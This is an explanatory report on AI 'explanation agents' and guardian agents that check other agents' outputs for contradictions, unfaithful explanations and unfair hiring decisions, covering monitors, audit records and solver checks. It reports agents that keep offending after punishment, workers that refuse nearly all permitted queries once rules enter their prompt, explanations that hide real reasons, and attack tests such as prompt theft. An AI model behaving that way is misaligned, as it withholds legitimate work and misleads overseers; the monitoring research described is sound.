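# Explanation agents as guardrails: checking other AI agents' outputs for consistent beliefs, honest explanations and fairness

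## What an explanation agent is and what it is asked to check

An explanation agent is a component of an AI system that reviews the work of other AI components. It reads their conclusions, writes out the reasons for them, and flags statements that cannot all be true, explanations that hide the real reasons, and unfair treatment of a person or group. The name is not standard. Researchers and vendors also use the terms "verifier", "judge", "supervisor" and "guardian agent", often for systems that do only part of this job.

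The components that an explanation agent checks are also agents. In current usage, an agent is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a database, and passes its result on. When several agents divide up a task and each one's output is the next one's input, they form a pipeline. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) lists error propagation, in which every later agent builds on an early mistake, among the characteristic problems of such systems.

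Suppose a company wants to hire a payroll clerk and has 1,000 applications. A reader agent extracts facts from each résumé, such as qualifications and years of experience. A scorer uses those facts to rate the applicant from 0 to 100 and writes a paragraph of reasons. A decider invites some candidates to interview, rejects the rest, and adds a one-line note on each. These three are the worker agents, and an explanation agent ("the reviewer") checks their output. The reviewer works from the trace, the stored record of each agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. For one applicant, the trace holds the résumé, the extracted facts, the rating with its reasons, and the decider's verdict and note.

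A guardrail is a check that can block, change or escalate an output before it takes effect. *guardscope* (2026) surveys a range of guardrails, including Llama Guard, a model that screens text against a safety policy; Presidio, which finds and removes sensitive data; and GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into code that checks another agent's actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an agent-based guardrail as sitting outside the model and its prompts. An instruction to "be fair" in the scorer's prompt would therefore not count, since the scorer could ignore it. The reviewer in the hiring example is a guardrail only if its flags can block, change or escalate a rejection before the letter goes out.

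### Explaining is one job and judging is another

The term "explanation agent" covers both explaining to a recruiter or an applicant, in plain words, how an output came about and deciding whether that output may pass. The evidence indicates that a model that is good at explaining outputs is not necessarily good at judging them.

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, tested three language models both as explainers, which turned technical output such as lists of the features that weighed most in a prediction into prose, and as verifiers, which accepted or rejected prose written by another model. The model qwen3:30b was the worst explainer, with 40.95% of its explanations faulty, but the best verifier, with 95.21% of its verdicts correct. The models were small, and these figures come from verifiers checking different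 explainers' work, so the exact ranking may not hold for larger models. The verifier also had a narrower task than a reviewer of hiring decisions would have. It checked the prose against the technical output but did not assess whether the original prediction was any good.

How a question is worded matters as much as which model answers it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations of denied requests, for which an exact check could show whether changing the facts an explanation named would have reversed the denial. Three language-model judges, asked whether the stated reasons were correct, rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings separated explanations that would have worked from ones that would not with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. (AUROC is the chance that a random good item gets a higher rating than a random bad one; 0.5 is a coin toss.) When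 asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, one of the same judges, GPT-6 Luna, reached 0.97, while Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. These results suggest that a general request to check an explanation is of little use, but that a specific question can work very well if the model is strong enough.

People also have trouble telling right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to exam problems too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Adding a one-sided justification raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%. Giving arguments for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. With 25 people in each condition, these differences in acceptance of wrong answers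 could be due to chance. The study's claim that justifications increased "false trust" is also doubtful, because its measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

But explanations can also help a reader catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, overcame 47.5% of the AI's errors when they had its explanation, against 27.5% when they saw only its prediction. More than half of the errors still got through. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for whether a justification helps its reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Fluent writing does not guarantee this, so it has to be measured separately.

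### Beliefs

The first check is for contradictions between the agents' beliefs, and a "belief" here can be several things. It can be an explicit probability, stored as a number that anyone with access can look up. Older software agents built on the belief-desire-intention model, which Sapkota and colleagues trace to uses such as air traffic control simulations, similarly stored their beliefs as explicit data. A belief can also be a claim in text, such as "the candidate has six years of experience". Or it can be a pattern of numerical activity inside the neural network that carries the information whether or not the agent states it.

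Most reviewers see only the text that the worker agents wrote and have no access to the networks behind it. Some tools translate a network's internal states into words, but the resulting descriptions are explanations that also need checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses one such method and gives the example of a description saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. This description is highly plausible but could still be wrong about what the network is doing.

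In practice, the reviewer therefore checks an agent's stated beliefs, which are the claims and probabilities that the agent's output commits it to, whatever goes on inside the model. A set of stated beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. Suppose the reader agent extracts four years of payroll experience, the scorer praises the candidate's six years, and the decider rejects the candidate for having under five. The scorer contradicts both of the others, and the reviewer should flag it. Probabilities can also be inconsistent, as when a candidate is given an 80% chance of meeting the requirements and a 40% chance of failing them.

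Agents' outputs can be consistent and still be wrong. If the reader agent misreads four years as six and the other agents repeat the figure, only a comparison with the résumé would expose the error.

### Reasons

The interpretability check examines the explanations that worker agents give for their own outputs. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, but only a faithful one names the factors that actually produced the output. Suppose the decider rejects a candidate with the note "too little experience", but would have invited the same candidate if the résumé had not shown a two-year career gap. The note is plausible enough for a recruiter to accept, but it is unfaithful because it omits the gap that led to the rejection.

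Language models are prone to this because they generate an explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). According to *State over Tokens* (2025), even the reasoning that many models write before answering can present a valid route to the solution that is not the one the model computed, and it can omit factors that affected the answer.

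An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is unjust. For example, "Rejected because the name sounds foreign" might be an entirely faithful explanation. Faithfulness still matters in such cases because a reviewer can act on a bad reason only if it is disclosed. It is also the hardest of the properties to establish. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and it calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

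### Fairness

Fairness can be judged across many decisions or for one person. Group fairness is a statistical relation between how groups are treated, such as equal invitation rates for men and women. For one applicant, fairness means that the result would have been the same if only their sex, ethnicity or other protected trait (one on which the law forbids discrimination) had been different. The usual test is a matched pair, two cases identical except for a cue to the trait, such as the name on the résumé.

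A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Say 500 men and 500 women apply and the decider invites 50 of each. The rates are equal, but some of the rejected women might have got an interview under a man's name, and some of the rejected men under a woman's. Now say the scorer never sees a name but takes off points for career gaps, which more of the women have. Swapping names would change nothing, but the company might still invite 60 men and 40 women. *FAIRTOPIA* (Vakali and Dimitriadis, 2025) lists the balance between group and individual fairness among the trade-offs that current methods handle badly.

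A reviewer cannot run either test on a single trace. Comparing invitation rates requires a running count over many applicants, and a matched pair requires a second run of the pipeline on an altered résumé. A reviewer that reads one file at a time can catch a rude remark about someone's age, but it cannot certify that the decision was fair.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "guardian agent" is older than language models. *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, a conference paper by Modgil and Fox with a 2009 copyright, described a Guardian agent that would argue with other medical software agents about whether their plans were safe. The paper presented work in progress, consisting of a scenario and the theory needed for it.

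A reference architecture (a template for designers) first circulated in 2023 made the explainer a named part of language-model agents. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents the template, which is based on a review of 57 studies. The explainer, the guardrails and a "black box recorder" (in effect, the trace) are separate plug-ins. The explainer sets out an agent's role, its limits and the rationale for its outputs, though Lu, Zhu and colleagues concede that verifying those explanations "can be challenging". They evaluated the template by matching it to two existing systems, without running an experiment. The explainer displays the agents' thoughts and products on screen in MetaGPT and summarises the logs in HuggingGPT, but it does not judge this material in either system.

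FAIRTOPIA, a position paper by Vakali and Dimitriadis, proposes three agents as fairness guardians: a planner for the data stage, an action agent for the modelling stage and an optimiser for deployment. The agents would draw on a large store of knowledge about human and machine bias and repeat their work until the system met its fairness goals or ran out of attempts. The paper reports no working system or tests.

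Industry adopted the term "guardian agents" through the research firm Gartner. IT Brew's *guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) credits Gartner with coining it, although Modgil and Fox used it earlier. Gartner's *Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users in 2025 and Beyond* (2024) forecast, without proposing a design, that 40% of chief information officers would demand such agents by 2028. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) sorted them into reviewers, which check content, monitors, which track actions for follow-up, and protectors, which adjust or block actions. Gartner's undated page *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* adds that maturing guardian agents will "explain the AI they oversee", so one component would both explain and guard. In March 2026, IT Brew reported Gartner's estimate that guardian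 agents received under 1% of companies' budgets for AI agents.

The closest design to a full explanation agent is probably the one in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025), where a reasoning agent compares the outputs of several models to find conflicts, faulty logic and unsupported claims. That agent also makes the final decision, so nothing independent reviews the decision. The systems with test results are narrower, and neither checks fairness. Mermigkis and colleagues built a check on explanations, and Naik, Xu and colleagues, from the vendor Vectara and Iowa State University, built guardrails on agents' tool calls (*GuardianAgentBench*, 2026).

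### Counting catches and false alarms

Judging whether a reviewer works requires three rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty, which depends on the worker agents and not on the reviewer. If human auditors checked all 1,000 decisions in the hiring example and found 50 faulty ones, the base rate would be 5%.

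| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%, and the base rate of faults is 5%. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, point to a real fault, because sound decisions are much more common than faulty ones.

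Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. The reviewer in the table is right 89.5% of the time, but a reviewer that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Mermigkis and colleagues report 95.21%, but accepting everything would already have scored about 78%, because the explainer in that pairing produced faulty output 22.23% of the time. They also count a sound explanation that the verifier accepts as a "true positive", where many other studies would use the term for a fault correctly flagged.

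Naik and colleagues report that their guardrails recovered 19.9% of agents' failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Recovery is probably a stricter standard than catching, since the agent also has to correct the mistake. If we treat the recovery rate as a catch rate, a guardrail with these rates would catch about 10 faults in the 1,000 hiring decisions, miss about 40 and raise about 5 false alarms.

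## Where to put the reviewer and what to let it see

A reviewer can prevent a fault only if it runs before the fault takes effect. In the hiring example, the company could put the reviewer in any of three places. It could sit between two agents and check the reader's extracted facts before the scorer uses them. It could sit at the end of the pipeline and hold each letter until it has read the whole trace. Or it could go through stored traces days or weeks after the letters have gone out.

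Checking between agents stops a mistake early. If the reader misreads six years of experience as four, the reviewer only has to compare one number with one résumé, and the scorer never receives the wrong figure. But this requires a check at every handoff, because a reviewer at the first one cannot catch a fault that arises later, such as a rejection note that contradicts the rating. A reviewer placed just before release can compare all the agents' outputs at once, but it comes too late if an agent has already done something irreversible, such as emailing the applicant's current employer for a reference. Reviewing stored traces delays nobody and suits comparisons of invitation rates, which need many decisions, but it helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if the company reopens the case.

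| Place | Delay per application | Cost | Faults it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents | One check per handoff | Highest, because checks multiply with agents | Errors that later agents would build on |
| Before release | One check | One reading of the full trace | A wrong letter, but no action that an agent has already taken |
| On stored traces | None | Adjustable, because a sample may do | The same fault in later applications |

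How long a check takes depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report on Aegis, a program from their group that compares an agent's tool calls with fixed policies before the calls run. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They estimate that a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

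Asking a model several times takes even longer. Joshi and Rudow (2026), in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, had a chain of GPT-5 agents label 112 chatbot replies about self-harm as safe or unsafe, and pass doubtful ones to a human. The chain took 12.3 seconds with one answer per agent, 42.1 with three and 83.6 with five. A single reviewing agent took 17.7 seconds. The one-answer chain was right 88% of the time, against 70% for the single agent, but most of that gain came from sending fewer cases to a human, which counted as not getting them right. The chain gave about 12 wrong labels per run, against about 15 for the single agent. It labelled an average of 1.0 unsafe replies as safe, against 0.2 for the single agent, a difference small enough to be chance.

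The experiments in *Guardrails Between Agents* suggest that penalising agents for faults found in stored traces would not improve their behaviour. In a simulated town of Grok agents, a strict rule blocked 341 forbidden acts across 18 runs before they took effect. When offenders were punished afterwards instead, they carried on as before, and in one study the median time to the next offence was one hour of game time. This is mostly evidence about one agent, whose prompt pushed it towards crime and which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study. The researchers also designed the protocol that enforced the rules. Still, it would be unwise to expect a worker agent to learn from a penalty; somebody has to change its prompt, its model or the rules around it.

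The same experiments show a risk in letting one organisation control the reviewer. When the organisation hosting the town cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. Neither happened when every organisation verified a shared record for itself. So if the company in the hiring example buys its scorer from a vendor, it should keep its own copy of the trace and not rely on the vendor's reviewer alone.

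### GuardAgent: turning rules into code

The reviewer in *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes a small program for each case and uses the program's output as its verdict. It receives the written rules, a description of the worker agent, the worker's request, and a log of the worker's reasoning and actions.

1. A language model writes a plan. It picks out the rules that apply to the request, finds the matching part of the worker's log, and says what to compare. Similar past cases, retrieved from a memory, serve as examples.
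2. The model turns the plan into code, using only functions from an approved list. If the code fails to run, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. The result is a verdict, "allow" or "deny", with the reasons for any denial.

Suppose the company's rule is that nobody with five or more years of payroll experience may be turned down for lack of experience. The plan would be to find the reader's figure for years of payroll experience, the decision and the stated reason. The code would deny the rejection if the figure was five or more and the stated reason was lack of experience.

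Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on two benchmarks they built. One has 316 database queries from hospital staff, and the reviewer must, for instance, stop a nurse from reading the diagnosis database. The other has 200 web tasks under six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. They compared GuardAgent with two alternatives, having the same language model judge directly, without code, and adding the rules to the worker's own prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

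| Method | Hospital, GPT-4 | Hospital, Llama 3.3 | Web, GPT-4 | Web, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.7 | 99.1 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Same model without code | 97.5 | 98.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| Rules in the worker's prompt | 81.0 | 87.9 | 77.5 | 69.5 |

Llama Guard scored 50.3% and 51.0%, about the same as guessing. This is expected because a nurse's query contains nothing offensive for it to detect.

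On the hospital queries, using code improves the verdicts only slightly but the reasons a lot. GPT-4 without code refused every forbidden query, but it named all the off-limits data in only 67.9% of them, compared with 97.5% for GuardAgent. For an explanation agent, the reasons matter as much as the verdict. In one case the model without code wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list of databases that nurses may read, an error that a program looking up the list cannot make.

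Putting the rules in the worker's prompt also made the worker worse at permitted tasks. With GPT-4, it correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted hospital queries, although it had answered all of them correctly before the rules were added. Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent did not cause this problem in any setting, but this does not fit their other figures. With Llama 3.3 on the web tasks, GuardAgent's precision (the share of its denials that were right) was 92.2%, which implies that it blocked about 8 of the 100 permitted actions.

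Current models would probably do better than these old ones, with or without code. But somebody must still be able to state the rule as a comparison of recorded facts. GPT-4 did worst on the broadest web rule, which restricted films, music and videos by country. A rule such as "Do not hold career gaps against applicants" would be harder still, because the log may not show that a gap played any part.

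### AgentDoG 1.5: holding the final reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, puts the check just before release. While the worker runs, a relay program copies its tool calls, results and drafts to the reviewer and arranges them into one trace. When the worker finishes, the system holds its reply while the reviewer, a small language model trained to judge such traces, writes an analysis and then a verdict of safe or unsafe. The system then releases or blocks the reply. Operators can use a dashboard to follow each verdict back to the recorded events.

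The designers placed the check before the final reply for two reasons. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would add a noticeable delay. Agent frameworks differ in where they let a developer interrupt the worker, but the common ones all allow it at this point.

The tests measured how often an unsafe reply still reached the user, on three sets of attacks against an agent.

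| Test set | No reviewer | AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard (prompt theft) | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench (selected cases) | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

AgentDoG clearly beat Llama Guard only on AgentHazard, where it still let through 70 of the 109 unsafe replies. The tests also covered only harm that blocking the reply could prevent. They included just 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their damage earlier, through actions in other systems. The results therefore don't measure the main weakness of a check at the end. They also don't include a false-alarm rate, so a reviewer that blocked every reply would have had a perfect score, with zero unsafe replies let through.

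*AgentDoG 1.5* emphasises that the model starts writing in under a second, but the verdict comes after the analysis. At the reported speeds and lengths, the larger model takes about 8 to 11 seconds to write the whole text. That delay is acceptable for a rejection letter but awkward in a live chat.

### Consensus: several models and one reasoning agent

In the designs so far, one worker produces the original answer. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* instead gives several models the same prompt and background material, and none of them sees another's answer. The system keeps all the answers word for word, and a separate reasoning agent compares them and writes the final output. Where the answers conflict, this agent can resolve the conflict, lower its confidence or mark the point as uncertain.

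In the hiring example, three different models might rate the same applicant 72, 70 and 41. The reasoning agent would find that the third model had counted only jobs with "payroll" in the title. With a single model, nobody would have known that the rating depended on which jobs were counted.

This setup needs at least four model calls instead of one. The scorers can run in parallel, so the delay is the slowest scorer's time plus the reasoning agent's. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on whether the models make different mistakes, which "How to choose and combine reviewer models" discusses.

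The paper applies the design to five tasks, including podcast scripts, dental images and psychiatric diagnosis. For the podcasts, it used Llama 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and it reports substantially fewer invented statements than a single model produced. But the evaluation puts qualities such as visible disagreement and traceable decisions ahead of accuracy, so it gives little evidence of how many errors the reasoning agent catches. The paper also treats differences between models as a form of explanation. These differences show which cases are doubtful, but not why any one model gave its rating, and they wouldn't reveal a bias that all three models share, such as penalising career gaps.

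### Explanatory Equilibrium: checking a few claims at random

Reading every trace in full takes a lot of work. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) suggest that workers attach to each proposal a sentence or two of text and a few short claims in a fixed format that a program can check. The reviewer audits only a random sample of the proposals and may check only some of the claims in each. In theory, a worker that cannot predict the audits has reason to be honest throughout.

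The theory comes down to a simple condition. Let V be what the worker gains if a bad proposal gets through, L what it loses if the reviewer detects the false claim, and p the chance of detection. If true and false claims cost the same to write, lying does not pay when

p × (V + L) ≥ V.

With V = 1 and L = 2, the chance of detection must be at least one in three.

In the experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent played a trader and another played a risk manager who could approve or reject trades. The trader's claims covered the purpose of the trade, two risk limits and its own confidence. The researchers looked mainly at trades just within the limits. When the trader made no claims, the manager approved at most 9% of these. With claims, it approved more than 96%, and about 1% or fewer of all approved trades broke the limits.

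The gain in approvals comes largely from the manager's rules, which told it to reject borderline trades that came without checkable claims. It is also doubtful that the audits kept the trader honest. In the tests of different rewards, audits took place 30% of the time, which capped the chance of detection at 30%. The theory requires a chance of one in three in the basic case and two in three when V = 2 and L = 1. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals were bad. When each audit covered a single claim, no audit failed, and still only 0.6% of approvals were bad. Most likely, GPT-4.1 seldom tried to cheat, so a more deceptive trader would test the idea better.

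The format is still useful. In the hiring example, the scorer could attach "payroll experience: 4 years", "source: résumé, page 1" and "career gap used: no". A program or a person can check the first two claims against the résumé in seconds. The third can't be looked up this way, though Bańka and Chudziak assume that a perfect record of the truth is available for every audit. They also did not test free text without the fixed claims, so it is unclear how much the format itself contributed.

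### Why the reviewer needs the steps as well as the result

SHAP and LIME, two common methods for explaining ordinary prediction programs, score each input feature by how far it pushed one prediction up or down. Applied to the decider, such a method might report that "4 years of experience" counted most against the applicant. If the résumé shows six years and the reader misread it, that report could be accurate and still miss the fault, because the error happened two steps earlier and the decider received the wrong figure as an input.

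Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in *From Features to Actions* (February 2026). They began with a task that suits feature scores, sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they altered the input slightly, the ranking of important words stayed much the same with a simple statistical model (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) but was less stable with a small neural network (0.61).

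They then took 50 runs of an agent that handles airline bookings. A GPT-5 judge read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. The fault most closely linked to failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on a booking that had since changed. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative reduction equal to 36 percentage points. The result is a correlation from a small number of runs. The percentages also imply 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28.

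A faulty step did not always spoil the result. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more mistakes. A reviewer that flagged every incorrect tool call would therefore flag many successful runs.

To compare the methods directly, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one per kind of fault, and used SHAP to see which marks best predicted success. The scores ranked the faults sensibly across all runs but could not locate the failure in any single run, because the marks don't record when anything happened. The experiment therefore adds little to the already strong argument that a score for the inputs of one step cannot reveal a mistake made in another. Feature scores are still useful for finding out what a single scorer responds to, as long as the reviewer also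 has the trace.

### What the record must contain

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and "verification signals", which are check results that indicate how far to trust the explanation. For the job adverts, the packet would contain the most important words, the advert with its predicted label, and the stability of the word ranking. For the airline agent, it would contain the steps from reasoning to action, the request with all tool results and changes of plan, and any faults found in the trace or when rerunning the task.

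Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor would need after a complaint, and arrive at five requirements:

- *Action recoverability:* the record shows what the agents did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- *Lifecycle coverage:* it includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs.
- *Policy checkability:* it has the facts needed to decide whether the agents followed the rules.
- *Responsibility attribution:* it links each action to whoever caused it, through any chain of delegation.
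- *Evidence integrity:* nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

Both proposals include inputs, tool results and intermediate claims. The packet is better for judging whether to believe an explanation, because it includes the results of checks, but it is weaker for establishing who was responsible and whether someone has edited the log. A reviewer of hiring decisions needs to do both, so the record below combines the two proposals for one invented applicant, a payroll clerk with a career gap.

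| Item | Record for applicant 417 | Part of the packet | Audit requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Résumé; job rule: at least five years of payroll work | Evidence and context | Policy checkability |
| Evidence | Résumé, page 1: "Payroll clerk, March 2019 to March 2023" | Evidence and context | Action recoverability |
| Tool result | Date calculator: 48 months | Evidence and context | Action recoverability |
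| Intermediate claims | Reader: 4 years. Scorer: 58 out of 100, "six years of payroll experience" | Explanation | Action recoverability |
| Decision | Reject: "under five years" | Explanation | Action recoverability |
| Retries and approvals | Scorer ran twice, first rating 71; no human approval | Evidence and context | Lifecycle coverage |
| Versions | Model and prompt of each agent; date of the job rule | Evidence and context | Responsibility attribution |
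| Responsibility | Recruiter started the run; decider acted on the second rating | – | Responsibility attribution |
| Protection | Each entry signed and linked to the one before | – | Evidence integrity |
| Checks | Reader matches résumé: yes. Scorer matches reader: no. Rerun without the career gap: not done | Verification signals | – |

With this record, the reviewer can confirm that the rejection followed the five-year rule and flag the scorer's "six years" as a contradiction. It can also ask why the scorer ran again after giving 71, since the record shows the earlier score and an ordinary log with only the final rating would not. The model and prompt versions matter because rerunning the case with a newer model or a different prompt would test a different system.

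Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant step recorded, compliance with that rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Without the date of the job rule, for instance, nobody could say whether the five-year minimum already applied when the decider rejected this applicant. A reviewer working on stored traces cannot recover the missing field afterwards. Even with the full record, the reviewer cannot tell whether the career gap influenced the rating without the rerun that the last row lists as not done.

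A complete record also creates a privacy problem, because it stores a great deal of personal data about people the company did not hire. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection law and mention redaction and restricted access as possible remedies, but they do not work out how much a company can remove before an audit fails. Their evidence that such records are practical comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

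### What companies offer

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) is a tutorial that builds an assistant for an investment firm. Guardrails check each request before a specialist agent receives it and check the answer before it goes out, and the software records a trace of the run. The tutorial also gives developers good advice that many vendors' pages omit, which is to measure their guardrails' precision and recall (the catch rate) on both hostile and normal requests. The assistant's tools return made-up data, so the tutorial shows how to assemble the parts but offers no evidence of how they perform at a real firm.

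In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the check comes before any action. The agent first plans which tools and actions it will use. According to Microsoft, the software then sends this plan to an external monitoring system and logs every exchange with it so that administrators can judge how well the monitor performs.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents as part of a set of security measures, which Abdo (2026) presented on the company's blog in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026) lists continuous risk assessment, blocked operations, reduced permissions and required human approval among the new controls. MediaPost wrote in *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) that Microsoft "is building" the tool, so it may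 not have been finished at the time. These controls are meant for agents that misuse their access, and a buyer should not assume that a product called a guardian agent would detect an unfair rejection by an agent that stays within its permissions. The press reports relay Microsoft's announcement and are not independent tests.

Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes a trial in lending operations that used all three of Gartner's types of guardian agent (monitors, reviewers and protectors) throughout the process, from working out what a customer wants to the final compliance check. For each guardian, the designers had to decide which output it supervises, what it tests for (such as invented facts or missing information) and what happens when the output fails. Deloitte's summary gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with the process before the trial, so the only support for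 its claim that guardian agents help reduce risk is the word of a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting them.

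## How to check agents' stated beliefs for contradictions

A reviewer can catch some contradictions by comparing two entries in the trace, such as a reader's figure of four years and a scorer's "six years". Others appear only when the reviewer compares three or more statements. Suppose that for a new applicant the reader extracts three years of payroll experience, the job rule requires five, and the scorer writes that she meets the experience requirement. These statements can't all be true, but any two of them could be. For example, she could meet a lower requirement with three years of experience, or meet the five-year requirement if she had worked for longer.

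A language model can miss a contradiction even when it reads the whole trace. A logic solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, is more dependable. Its answer is right as long as the formulas are right and it finishes in time. The hard part is turning the agents' sentences into formulas.

### The solver procedure

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a procedure for one model that answers several questions about the same case file, a set of facts and rules. A reviewer can also apply it to a pipeline of agents by treating each agent's claim as another answer about the applicant.

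1. *Extract the commitments.* A language model turns each answer into a formula. An answer can class a statement as entailed by the case file, contradicted by it, or unknown. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the opposite, and "unknown" commits it to nothing.
2. *Join them to the premises.* The program adds the new commitment to the formulas for the case file and to all earlier commitments.
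3. *Test the whole set.* The solver checks whether everything can be true together. If so, the answer stands.
4. *Find the conflict.* If not, the solver returns an "unsat core", a group of commitments that cannot all be true given the case file. This group is not always the smallest possible, but a program can shrink it by removing commitments one at a time and testing again.
5. *Repair with the least change.* The model sees the conflicting commitments and proposes a revision, which the solver tests. The revision can change or weaken the latest answer, or withdraw earlier ones. The procedure prefers to withdraw as few earlier commitments as possible, then to keep the latest answer, then to use the simplest formula. After two failed attempts, it drops the new commitment and sets the answer to "unknown".

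Salla and colleagues write the accumulated belief state after t answers as

Bₜ = φ(P) ∧ ψ(q₁, a₁) ∧ ψ(q₂, a₂) ∧ … ∧ ψ(qₜ, aₜ).

P is the case file and φ(P) is its translation into logic. Each ψ(q, a) is the commitment an agent makes by giving answer a to question q, and ∧ means "and". The answers are consistent if Bₜ can be made true. If Bₜ₋₁ can be made true but Bₜ cannot, the latest answer has exposed a contradiction, although an earlier answer may be the false one.

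For the applicant with three years of experience, the formulas are:

- Job rule (premise): the applicant meets the requirement if and only if years ≥ 5
- Reader: years = 3
- Scorer: the applicant meets the requirement

The rule and the reader's claim together imply that she does not meet the requirement, which contradicts the scorer's claim. The conflicting set therefore contains both agents' claims, which the rule makes incompatible. Changing either claim or the rule would remove the contradiction.

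| Possible repair | When it is right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Change the scorer's claim to "not met" | She really has three years | Résumé |
| Correct the reader's "three years" | The reader missed a job | Résumé |
| Correct the formula for the rule | The minimum has changed, or bookkeeping also counts | Dated job rule in the trace |

The procedure would change the scorer's claim, because the reader's claim came earlier and the rule is fixed. Salla and colleagues take this preference for small changes from the theory of belief revision, which logicians developed in the 1980s. It is reasonable when there is no other reason to prefer one claim over another. In a pipeline, though, the reader's claim comes first only because the reader runs first. If the résumé shows six years, the repair would make the file consistent by replacing the scorer's true claim with a false one. A reviewer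 should therefore use the conflicting set to decide what to look up, and choose a repair only after checking the résumé and the rule.

The solver also needs facts that people take for granted. "Three years of payroll experience" and "six years of payroll experience" conflict only if the formulas state that an applicant has a single total. The translation can also create a false contradiction, for example by treating both figures as payroll experience when the scorer's "six years" includes jobs outside payroll.

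### How well the procedure works

Salla and colleagues built a benchmark of 390 case files about matters such as scheduling and access control, with about five linked questions per set. The table shows their main results for the model DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Consistent sets | Correct answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.63 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
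| Solver check | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.55 |

Voting does little to make answers consistent because it settles each question separately. It gave the most correct answers, slightly more than the full solver procedure, but left over a third of the sets contradictory, which shows that consistency and accuracy are separate goals.

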